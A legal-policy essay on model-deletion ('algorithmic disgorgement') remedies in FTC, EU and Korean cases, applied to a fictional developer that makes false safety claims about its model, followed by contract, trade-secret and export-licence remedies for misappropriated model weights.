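Cambridge Analytica wanted to predict American voters' personalities from their Facebook activity. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University lecturer, whose app paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and let it download some of their Facebook data. At first, half of the participants refused the download. The firm and Kogan then promised them that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to the person's profile. Commissioner Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, inferred that the promise had probably changed many people's minds.

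Kogan used participants' survey answers and the pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score their Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey. The app collected data on at most 270,000 users and on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Deleting only the profiles would have left the firm with a working algorithm that it could apply to anyone whose likes it obtained later.

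The FTC's *Final Order* therefore required the firm to destroy the data and any work product, including "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from the data. Because of the words "in part", the firm had to destroy an algorithm even if most of its training data was lawful. The FTC also permanently banned the firm from using, selling or benefiting from the data or anything derived from it. If the firm secretly kept a copy, it would violate the order again each time it used that copy.

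Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the agency treated the allegations as undisputed, and nobody argued that the clause about algorithms went too far. Kogan and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled separately and also agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it.

### Everalbum

According to the FTC, Everalbum told users of its photo-storage app, Ever, that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But Everalbum turned it on automatically for most users and gave them no way to turn it off. Only people in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union had a choice, as Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* notes. Everalbum also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

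Everalbum settled, and the order became final in 2021. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing a person's face, unless the person had expressly agreed to them. By the same deadline, it had to destroy all "Affected Work Product", a term that covered every model or algorithm the company had built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information from Ever's users.

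The order let Everalbum keep a person's embedding if that person consented, but it made no such exception for models. A company can delete one person's embedding without affecting the others, but a model trained on everyone's photos has no separate part for each user.

The wording of a deletion order can affect whether it covers distilled models. Suppose the fictional developer Alder promised patients that it would not train on their hospital records, then used them to train its model Heron. The Everalbum definition would cover Heron and any version that Alder fine-tuned from it. If Alder also used distillation, training a small new model only on Heron's answers, it could argue that it developed the small model using those answers and not the records. This argument would be weaker under the Cambridge Analytica wording, because the answers came from a model that itself "originated" in the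 records. An agency could avoid the argument by naming distilled models in the order.

### Children's data and harmful use

In March 2022 the FTC and the Department of Justice extended the deletion remedy to a case of missing consent. Kurbo, a subsidiary of WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight and collected their health information and other data without the parental consent that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*.

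The FTC announced that the settlement let the companies keep children's data if parents consented afterwards, but required them to destroy any affected work product that used illegally collected data. The definition of affected work product, quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), uses almost the same wording as Everalbum's, but refers to children's personal information instead of biometric information. This was the first time the FTC had used the remedy in a COPPA case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

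The FTC went further in December 2023, when it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over the company's use of AI face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no reasonable procedures to prevent harm to customers. It charged the company with unfairness rather than deception, so it did not need to identify a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

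In February 2024, a federal judge entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* against Rite Aid. The order required the company to delete the photos and videos it had collected for face recognition, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid also agreed not to use face recognition in its stores for five years.

The rest of the Rite Aid order may be a more useful template for AI safety cases than the deletion clause. The company must test any biometric surveillance system it uses before deployment and at least once a year, in conditions that closely match real use. It must stop using the system if it lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that serious risks to customers remain. If Alder had lied about testing Heron on drug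 dosages, a similar clause would keep Heron out of hospitals until Alder had done the tests, much like California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. Alder would still have the model and could repair it.

### Copies held by others and proof of deletion

The orders differ most in how they treat people who had already received the data or models.

| | Cambridge Analytica | Everalbum | Rite Aid |
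|---|---|---|---|
| Time to delete models | 10 days | 90 days | 45 days |
| Others who had received the data or models | The firm had to give the FTC their names and contact details | No specific clause | The company had to tell them to delete and demand written confirmation |
| Proof of the company's own deletion | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement |

Each order also binds the company's officers and employees, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with the company. A customer that bought a copy of a model years earlier and uses it independently would probably not be bound. This could have mattered in Everalbum's case, because the company, now called Paravision, sells face-recognition technology to businesses and governments.

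The FTC could have used Cambridge Analytica's list to decide whom to investigate, but it would have needed a separate case or settlement to make those people delete anything. Rite Aid itself had 60 days to identify every outside recipient except government bodies, send each one the complaint and the order, and instruct it to delete the images and any models derived from them. It then had to forward the replies to the FTC. A recipient that refused would not have broken the order, but the FTC would have known its name and could have opened an investigation.

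A sworn statement makes lying about deletion a crime, but it does not prove that the company deleted anything. Certificates had already failed in the Cambridge Analytica case. After news reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete its users' data, and Kogan and a British affiliate of the firm certified that they had. Four years later, Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. Those certificates went to Facebook, so a false one carried less legal risk than a false oath to the government.

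The Everalbum order lets the FTC check compliance by demanding further sworn reports and records within ten days, interviewing employees who agree to talk, and having its staff pose as customers. If a law or court order forced the company to keep something, it had to describe what it was keeping and why.

A year after the order, Paravision reported to the FTC that it had filed all its deletion statements on time and that the technology it sold had not been trained on data from the Ever app. It said the training data came from public datasets, consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and Europe. The order did not require an outside expert to confirm any of this. Technical tests can sometimes show whether one model derives from another, but the deletion clauses in these orders did not require them.

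### Where the FTC gets the power

When Daniel Wilf-Townsend surveyed the law in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), no American statute dealt specifically with model deletion. The FTC has relied on general powers, such as its power to issue cease-and-desist orders. Phillips cited *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision that allows the FTC to write an order broad enough to prevent violations similar to the one it found. Courts also expect the remedy to be reasonably related to the violation. Phillips listed the deletion clause among the order's terms but did not explain separately why it met that standard.

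The case for ordering deletion is that if Everalbum had only promised not to mislead anyone again, it could have gone on selling whatever it had built from its users' photos. The main objection is that a "cease and desist" order controls a company's future conduct, whereas making a company destroy something it already owns looks like a punishment, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception.

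In federal court, the FTC relies on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows permanent injunctions. For decades it also used that section to recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, holding unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorise money awards. The Court reasoned that an injunction is meant to stop or prevent wrongdoing, not to compensate for past harm. The FTC can still get money in other ways, such as penalties for breaking a specific rule. It obtained $1.5 million in such penalties from Kurbo and its parent.

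The FTC announced its settlement with Everalbum before the ruling in *AMG*, which did not concern AI models, so the agency did not invent model deletion to get around the ruling. But the ruling made deletion more valuable to the FTC, because deletion may be the only costly remedy available against a company that deceives customers for the first time.

It also gave defendants a new argument. The remedy's other name comes from disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of wrongdoing and is one of the money remedies that the FTC lost under Section 13(b). The FTC can reply that deletion prevents future use of a model, as an injunction should. That reply is strong when the model itself keeps causing harm, as the FTC alleged of Rite Aid's system, but weaker when the model is harmless and only the company's data collection was unlawful.

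Wilf-Townsend reported that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, and Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review when it settled. Judges approved the Kurbo and Rite Aid orders, but neither company contested them. Wilf-Townsend argued that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate, because it covers models built "in whole or in part" with unlawful data, regardless of how much that data contributed.

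These companies also probably had less to lose than a leading AI developer would. Paravision could keep selling face recognition trained on other images. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training its main model would have a much stronger reason to take the FTC to court. Once an agreed order is final, however, the company can owe civil penalties for each violation.

### A more reluctant FTC

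Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that deletion was a common term in privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025. On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that orders to delete data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options were on the table, but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Duball (2026) noted in *IAPP Global Summit 2026* that Meador was speaking for himself, not for the whole agency. The FTC's settlements are consistent with his view. For example, it required no deletion in a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney, Hughes and Whitford reported.

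The FTC has also begun cancelling older AI orders. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews, of giving its customers the means to deceive people. Rytr agreed to stop offering a review-writing service. The order did not involve deleting a model. The FTC set it aside on 22 December 2025, its first such action under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The plan called for the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation.

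In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that the original complaint against Rytr had not described a violation. Some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any fraud. The FTC reasoned that an order that corrected no violation burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

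That reasoning would not help a developer that lied about its own model. The FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. But Rytr's settlement lost its force after about a year, and Rytr could then offer its service again. If the FTC cancelled a deletion order after a year, a company that had complied would already have destroyed its model.

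Meador spoke on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving an outside company personal data on millions of users. That company was Clarifai, a facial-recognition firm in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai's founder asked for access to OkCupid's data in 2014, and OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, with location and demographic information, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The companies had no formal agreement, and OkCupid put no limits on how Clarifai could use the data.

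The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect and share data, but does not require them to pay or delete anything. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier settlements, this one also imposes no continuing compliance programme. The FTC did not charge Clarifai, so no order bound the company that had the photos and the models. Under a clause like Rite Aid's, OkCupid would at least have had to ask Clarifai to delete them and report its response.

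Clarifai deleted the models anyway. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and on 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models built from them and had not shared the data with anyone else. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. The Next Web reported that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them still exist.

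### Data-protection authorities

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, explicitly allows a national authority to order a company to erase personal data or stop processing it. The GDPR does not mention AI models, so to order a model's deletion, an authority has to connect the model to personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that an authority can order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase that data. Where that is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The Board also said that a company using someone else's model should check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully. Marsh Health, the fictional hospital supplier that licensed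 Heron, would therefore have to ask Alder where the training data came from.

The outcome can depend on whether the model is anonymous. In the Board's view, a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, and the unlawful training should not affect that use. If testers could make Heron repeat a patient's diagnosis, Alder would risk losing the model. If they could not, Alder could still face a fine for the training but would have a good argument for keeping Heron. The FTC's clauses apply whether or not anyone can extract personal data from the model, because they depend on how the company made it.

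In February 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to erase the data it held on people in Italy, including their facial biometrics. The order concerned the stored data. Clearview disputes that European law applies to it and has refused to pay its European fines.

A South Korean regulator went further and ordered the company that held a model to destroy it. In January 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million users to another payment company, Alipay, without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts to cover purchases from Apple. The Commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Like Clarifai, Alipay had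 built its model with data it received from another company.

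## Whether deletion fits a false safety claim

In most deletion cases, the company's wrongdoing helped make the model. Everalbum trained its face-recognition models on photos of people who had not agreed to it, so the deletion order took away something the company had produced by breaking its promise. A false safety claim usually comes after the model is trained. If the fictional developer Alder trains its model Heron lawfully and then lies about testing it on drug dosages, the lie may win customers or a regulator's approval, but Heron would exist without it. To undo the effects of the lie, a court would cancel the sales and leave the model in place.

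One reply is that the lie got Heron released. If Alder's own safety framework would have barred the release after an honest test report, everything Heron has earned is a result of the lie. That is a good argument for withdrawing Heron and making Alder give up the earnings. It does not quite justify deletion, because if Alder had been honest, it would still have had Heron and could have released it after fixing the problem.

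But the lie can help produce a later model. Suppose hospitals sent Heron two million questions because they believed it had passed its tests, and Alder used those questions to train Heron 2. Alder would not have had the questions without the lie, so Heron 2 is in much the same position as Everalbum's models. Investigators should therefore ask what Alder did with the data it got from the customers it misled.

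Another reply is that the danger lies in the weights. If Heron can give instructions for making a nerve agent, a filter only hides the ability, and anyone who steals the weights can use them without the filter. On this view it does not matter why Heron exists, but the lie does not matter either, just as it does not matter for a withdrawal under the EU AI Act. The lie is still useful as evidence. A court might let an honest developer keep a dangerous model in secure storage, but it would have good reason to refuse a developer that had hidden its test results.

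### Deletion as a deterrent

Supporters of model deletion wrote mainly about misused data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, called deletion "an innovative and promising remedy", arguing that companies should not profit from illegal data practices. The law professor Tiffany Li used the term "algorithmic shadow" for the effect that data leaves on a model even after the company deletes the data. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, argued that the threat of deletion would deter indiscriminate data collection and reduce technology companies' advantage over law enforcement in information and power. Li accepted that model deletion could also harm smaller companies and discourage innovation.

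Wilf-Townsend also sees a practical advantage in deletion, because an agency that orders it does not have to put a monetary value on lost privacy or work out how large a fine would change a huge company's behaviour. A large enough fine could deter just as well, but the company could keep using the model after paying it.

Li's argument does not apply to false safety claims, because a lie about testing does not change the model's weights, but the argument from deterrence still applies. Suppose a false report lets Alder launch Heron three months early and earn an extra $100 million, and the authorities catch one lie in four. Alder would expect to pay a quarter of any fine on average, so the fine must exceed $400 million to make lying unprofitable. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

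Alder would lose much more than that through deletion, but the loss would depend on Heron's value when the order arrived, not on what Alder had gained by lying. If the authorities acted within weeks, Alder could lose a new and valuable model over a minor exaggeration. If the case took three years, Alder would probably have replaced Heron already and would lose almost nothing. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September. A fine based on the gain would not shrink as the model aged.

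Threatening deletion for every false statement could also make developers say less, and would give them another reason to keep their assurances vague. If the authorities threatened deletion only for deliberate lies, an engineer who found a mistake in a published report would have less reason to keep quiet about it.

### "No bad bytes"

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording a "no bad bytes" rule. He points out that one unlawfully used 500-word blog post would be enough to require the deletion of OpenAI's main models. He also gives the example of Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using Shakespeare's plays had been illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to delete GPT-4, even though most of the model's value lies in work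 such as writing code and translating documents.

Under ordinary disgorgement law, a wrongdoer normally gives up the net profit attributable to the wrong. The claimant must offer evidence for a reasonable approximation of that profit, and courts exclude gains too remote from the wrongdoing. The FTC's deletion clauses include none of these requirements. Wilf-Townsend thinks the early orders were probably fair anyway, because Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have got most of their models' value from the unlawful data.

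He worries more about private lawsuits. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to destroy OpenAI's models in its copyright case. If a plaintiff with a tiny loss could make the same threat, a company might pay far more than the loss to settle. A false safety claim could make this problem worse, since every customer who read it might sue.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge begin with a rough estimate of what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the wrongdoing. If most of the value did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge should consider how culpable the company was, and whether deletion would hurt the company much more than keeping the model would hurt the plaintiff. The judge should also consider the public's interest, including that of people who rely on the model. A private plaintiff usually also has to show that money would not make up for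 the harm, though the FTC does not have to.

He compares this to cases where someone builds partly on a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbour money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know about it. They are less sympathetic to a builder who knew. Judges also start out favouring the neighbour, because the builder has broken the law.

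The judge must also look for a narrower order that would work. The FTC chose one in 2023, when it accused Amazon of keeping recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices and using them to improve speech recognition. The order barred Amazon from training future models on recordings it should have deleted, but let it keep the models it already had.

Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article in the online journal Jotwell, objected that valuing the unlawful data could remove one of the main benefits of deletion, that it requires no calculation. Valuation may be easier for a safety claim. Alder's sales records show which hospitals bought Heron after the claim, but not which of them believed it. The value attributable to the claim will usually be a small share of the model's total value, so an argument for deletion would have to rely on Alder's culpability and the danger of leaving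 Heron in existence.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that deletion has become two remedies. The first destroys models built from wrongly collected data, and resembles disgorgement. The second destroys models that harm people in use, however they were built, and resembles a product recall. A recall depends on a defect that shows up repeatedly in foreseeable use, so it can apply even when the maker did nothing wrong.

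Amazon once built a tool for screening job applications that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon edited the tool to ignore that word, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and scrapped it. Lee thinks an order to delete the tool would have been reasonable, because it had only one likely use and a smaller repair might not have worked.

Lee is more critical of the FTC's order against Rite Aid. Many of the failings in that case were human decisions. Rite Aid put most of its face-recognition systems in areas where white people were not the largest group, and an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. A perfectly accurate system would not have corrected the choice of stores or the staff's overreactions. Deletion also had little effect on Rite Aid, because other companies had developed the technology and Rite Aid's business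 was not building models.

If Alder lies about Heron's tests, the right remedy under Lee's approach depends on what the lie concealed. If Heron answers dosage questions well, it has no defect to recall, and the harm is that hospitals paid for an assurance they did not get. If it gives dangerous answers, a recall of some kind makes sense. Jotwell notes Lee's point that product recalls escalate from warning labels and minor repairs up to an end to production and refunds. A court that could only order deletion could not choose a milder step.

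Lee also emphasises the people who depend on a model and have done nothing wrong. One company might use a language model to screen job applicants, with biased results, while another uses it harmlessly to summarise emails. Deleting the model would break both products. The second company could switch to another model quickly if it had only written prompts, but not if it had done a lot of fine-tuning. These customers can also be hard to find. Lee mentions the "scream test", in which engineers briefly switch a service off to see who complains.

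### Evolv and the right to cancel

The FTC has dealt with a false safety claim about an AI product without ordering deletion. In November 2024 it sued Evolv Technologies, whose weapons scanners were in more than 800 American schools. Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and that false alarms reached 50% after the school made the scanners more sensitive.

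The case also concerned a favourable test report that Evolv had promoted as the work of a fully independent third party. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment and worked with the third party to remove negative findings, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). The BBC had separately reported that Evolv's claim that the UK government had tested and approved its technology was false. Evolv settled without admitting the allegations, and said the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

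A judge entered the settlement attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 5 December 2024. Evolv may not make claims about its products' performance or any test results without reliable evidence. It also had to tell certain schools that they could cancel their multi-year contracts within 60 days and owe nothing for the period after cancellation. Evolv kept its technology, went on selling it and did not have to refund earlier payments.

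The right to cancel covered schools that had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more, or had added scanners after more than 45 days of use. The order does not explain these exclusions, but two of them remove customers who had already seen the scanners in use and probably depended less on the advertising. A court could likewise give a right to cancel to hospitals that had bought Heron without a trial of their own.

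Of the 65 schools that had the right to cancel, 60 kept their contracts, according to *Evolv retains 92% of education clients post-FTC resolution* (2025). Evolv (2025) estimated that it would lose 24 scanners and $445,000 in annual revenue. The schools that stayed may have been satisfied, but some may have had no replacement for the scanners or may not have wanted to explain their removal to parents. The notice they received said only that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading, with a link for more information, and did not mention the knife. Hospitals deciding whether to keep Heron would need to know which claim was false and what later tests had found.

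The commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could order even this much. Holyoak (2024) supported the case in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* but argued that the right to cancel rewrote contracts and worked like a refund, a remedy the FTC could not obtain under Section 13(b) after the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG*. Ferguson thought the agency was on the "very edge" of its authority but within it. In his view, a company that enforces a contract it won by deception is still breaking the law, and an injunction can stop it. He added that the order did not undo the contracts completely, because the schools got no money back.

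Section 19 of the FTC Act does allow refunds, but only if the company broke a specific rule, or if the FTC first wins a cease-and-desist order and then shows in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A deliberate lie by Alder could meet that standard, but an honest mistake would not.

### Three false claims about Heron

Suppose Heron cost $300 million to train and earns $80 million a month. It has 20 million users, and 4,000 companies have built products on it. Hospitals and their suppliers account for $4 million of the monthly revenue. If a court ordered Alder to delete Heron, Alder would need nine months to train and test a replacement. It would lose $720 million in revenue and spend another $300 million, a total of just over $1 billion before counting any savings on running costs.

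Alder first tells hospitals that it has tested Heron on 5,000 dosage questions, when it has not run the test. The lie can account for at most the hospital revenue, 5% of the total, so deleting Heron would be far out of proportion. Alder is culpable, since somebody there almost certainly knew the claim was false, but nobody yet knows whether Heron's answers are dangerous. A judge could instead bar hospital use until an outside laboratory had run the test. If that took two months and cost $2 million, Alder would lose $10 million in total, about a hundredth of the cost of deletion, and most of Heron's users would notice nothing.

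But this would not be enough to deter Alder. If it had sold to hospitals for a year, it would have earned $48 million from them and still be $38 million ahead. The judge would need to add refunds or a penalty. If Heron then failed the test, Alder would have to keep it out of hospitals until a repaired version passed.

Now suppose Alder says its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. The claim was based on honest tests, but a user discovers that the filter misses almost every request in Welsh. This is more dangerous than a missing dosage test because it affects people who have never used Heron. Alder can fix the filter in three weeks for $5 million. A regulator could reasonably suspend the whole model until outside testers had checked the repair, which would cost Alder about $55 million in revenue. The regulator could instead let Heron stay online with all chemistry questions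 blocked, if testers confirmed that the block worked in every language.

The honest mistake could therefore cost Alder more than the invented test did. That is acceptable if suspension is meant to protect people, but adding a heavy fine would be unfair. Deletion would make little sense when three weeks' work could fix the problem.

In the worst case, Alder's testers get usable nerve-agent instructions from Heron, and Alder's executives remove the finding from the published report. Alder's framework would have barred the release. Six months later, an employee reveals the original report. By then Heron has earned $480 million, arguably nearly all of it because of the lie. If one user in ten million wants to make a nerve agent, Heron has two such users.

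A right to cancel would not help, because those two people would not cancel. Refunds would take money from Alder without making anyone safer. Alder could add a filter, but a court would have little reason to trust Alder's reports on how well it worked. The judge should suspend Heron for everyone and appoint an outside monitor who can inspect Alder's servers. The judge might then give Alder six months to remove the ability, perhaps by unlearning, which does not yet work reliably. If outside testers could still obtain the instructions after that, the judge would have a strong case for ordering deletion.

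| Remedy | Test never run | Filter with a gap | Ability knowingly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension until retested | For hospitals only | For everyone, or for chemistry questions | For everyone, at once |
| Repair | Only if the test finds a fault | Yes | Only if outsiders confirm that the ability is gone |
| Refunds | Yes, for hospitals | Little reason | Yes, but they do not reduce the danger |
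| Outside monitoring | To run the test | To check the repair | To control the model as well |
| Right to cancel | Yes, for hospitals | Little use | Little use |
| Deletion | Out of proportion | Out of proportion | If repair fails |

Most of these cases need more than one remedy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a guide to remedies for harm from social media and chatbots, draws on nearly 100 past remedies and sorts them into prevention, mitigation and governance. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped write the guide, says a combination will be necessary.

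Outside monitoring is the hardest of the alternatives to run. A judge would have to choose a competent monitor, make Alder pay for the work and decide between rival experts when Alder disputed the findings. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion may sometimes be preferable simply because a court can administer it more easily. That argument is weaker than it looks in Heron's case, because somebody would still have to check that Alder had deleted every copy.

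Suspending Heron would at first disrupt the 4,000 companies that built products on it as much as deleting it would. After six months the difference would matter a great deal, because those companies could return to a repaired model but not to a deleted one. Wilf-Townsend also cites Jeremy Straub's proposal to open condemned models to the public instead of destroying them. This could preserve a scientifically useful model trained on unlawful data, but opening Heron would give everyone the nerve-agent instructions.

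A deletion order against Heron would need to cover more than the FTC's orders did. Heron is the best evidence of what Alder concealed, so the monitor should hold a sealed copy until the lawsuits are over. The order should also apply to the intermediate versions that Alder saved during training, which may have the same ability. Alder would still have its data and code, so it could rebuild Heron for about $300 million unless the order required outside tests before Alder released a successor.

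## Recovering a model obtained by false promises

When a recipient lies to get a model, the developer usually has to go to court itself. Suppose a laboratory, Brightwater, promises the developer Alder that it will keep the weights of Alder's model Heron on its own secure machines. Alder then learns that Brightwater has copied the weights elsewhere, and it wants back every copy and anything Brightwater built from Heron.

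### Ending the licence

Alder's simplest first step is to try to end the licence under its contract with Brightwater. It must show that Brightwater broke a term that allows Alder to do so, and it must follow any steps the contract sets, such as giving written notice and 30 days to fix the breach. If the contract has no termination clause, Alder can usually end it only for a material breach, meaning one serious enough to defeat the purpose of the deal. Moving the weights would almost certainly qualify, because Alder would not have sent them without the security promise.

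Ending the licence removes Brightwater's permission, but Brightwater still has the files. A careful developer therefore adds a clause requiring the recipient to return or destroy every copy and certify that it has done so. If Brightwater refuses, a judge can order it to comply. The judge can also issue a temporary order within days if Alder is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The case for such an order is good when nobody has yet posted the weights online.

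If the clause covers only "the model", Brightwater can argue that a version it fine-tuned is its own work. The contract also binds only Alder and Brightwater, so Alder has no claim under it against a company that got a copy from Brightwater.

### Undoing the contract for fraud

Rescission treats a contract as if the parties had never made it, and each side gives back what it received. To rescind under the general American rule, Alder must show that Brightwater made a false statement that was either a lie or important enough to sway a reasonable person. Alder must also show that it signed because of the statement and was justified in relying on it.

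An honest mistake can therefore be enough for rescission. If Brightwater wrote that its servers had passed a security audit, but the audit had covered a different building, Alder could rescind without proving that anyone lied. To win damages for fraud, it would normally have to prove that Brightwater knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

Fraud is harder to prove from a broken promise than from a false statement of fact, because a broken promise is fraudulent only if Brightwater did not mean it when it signed. If a new director decided two months later to move the weights, Brightwater broke the contract but did not obtain the weights by fraud. Alder would need evidence of Brightwater's intentions from before the signing, such as an email discussing where the copies would go. Alder can make fraud easier to prove by also asking recipients for facts, such as an audit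 report and a list of the staff who will have access.

Alder also has to act promptly. If it discovered the lie in March and accepted fees until September, a court may decide that it chose to keep the contract. Rescission is worth the extra trouble mainly when the contract favours Brightwater, for example by capping damages or letting it keep fine-tuned versions, because rescission would cancel those terms too. Brightwater could return the weights and keep a copy, so Alder must ask the judge to order deletion as well as return.

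### Trade-secret claims

Trade-secret law is a better fit for model weights because it was written to protect information and can apply to people who weren't party to the contract. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to these suits partly because other intellectual property protection for AI is weak.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Alder must show that it took reasonable measures to keep Heron's weights secret, that the weights are valuable because competitors do not have them and cannot easily work them out, and that Brightwater acquired, used or disclosed them wrongfully. The Act lists "misrepresentation" among the improper ways of acquiring a secret, along with theft and bribery. Breaking a duty of secrecy also counts, so Alder can win without proving what Brightwater intended when it signed.

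In a trade secret case, a judge can forbid further use and require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret, which can include returning and deleting files. In 2017 Waymo accused an engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he left to found a company that Uber bought. The judge ordered Uber to use all its authority over him to get the files back, and to account for everyone who had seen them. The engineer had refused to cooperate, citing his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him that same month. Even with the order, nobody could be sure that all the files had come back.

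In extraordinary circumstances a judge can have federal marshals seize property without warning the defendant. Alder would have to show that Brightwater would ignore or evade an ordinary order. Judges rarely grant such seizures, but one could work well if the only stray copy of Heron were on a known server. The Act also allows damages, and up to twice that amount again if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

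### Once the weights are public

Trade-secret protection ends when the secret becomes generally known. In 1999 a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs appeared online, and a DVD industry group sued people who had posted it. A California appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction in 2004 because the evidence showed that the program had probably spread too widely for its contents to still be secret. The court added that posting a secret online does not always destroy it, for instance if the posting is obscure or brief.

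Alder's chances therefore depend on speed. If Brightwater put Heron on a little-known site for an hour, Alder could still ask the courts to protect the model. After thousands of downloads, Alder probably could not stop the volunteers who made Heron-Law and Heron-Small from the posted copy. Brightwater would still owe damages. In most states a judge could also keep a ban on Brightwater in place for a while after the secret was out, to remove the head start it had gained.

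A buyer who acted in good faith is not liable until it knows, or has reason to know, that the seller had no right to sell the model. Suppose that, before the weights became public, Brightwater sold a copy to a start-up called Tern, which believed the sale was legitimate. If Alder then sends Tern a letter with evidence that it was not, Tern's use after that date is knowing, and Alder can sue. It would have to sue Tern separately, because an order against Brightwater would not normally bind an independent company.

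Tern might still keep the model. If a ban would be unfair to someone in Tern's position, the Act lets the judge allow the use to continue in return for a reasonable royalty. That compromise makes sense for a manufacturing process, but a royalty would not stop the model from giving nerve-agent instructions. Alder would have to persuade the judge that public safety outweighs the money Tern has spent on its product.

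### Revoking an export licence

The government has its own remedy if Alder needed an export licence to send the weights, as Anthropic's foreign transfers did in June 2026. A licence application states who will receive the item and what it will be used for. Making a false or misleading statement to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in connection with an export is a violation, and the parties must also tell BIS if an important fact changes.

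BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice or going to court. It can also ban a violator from taking part in American exports, and impose a civil penalty of more than $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A wilful violation is a crime. Even if Brightwater deceived Alder and Alder passed on the false statement innocently, BIS could revoke the licence.

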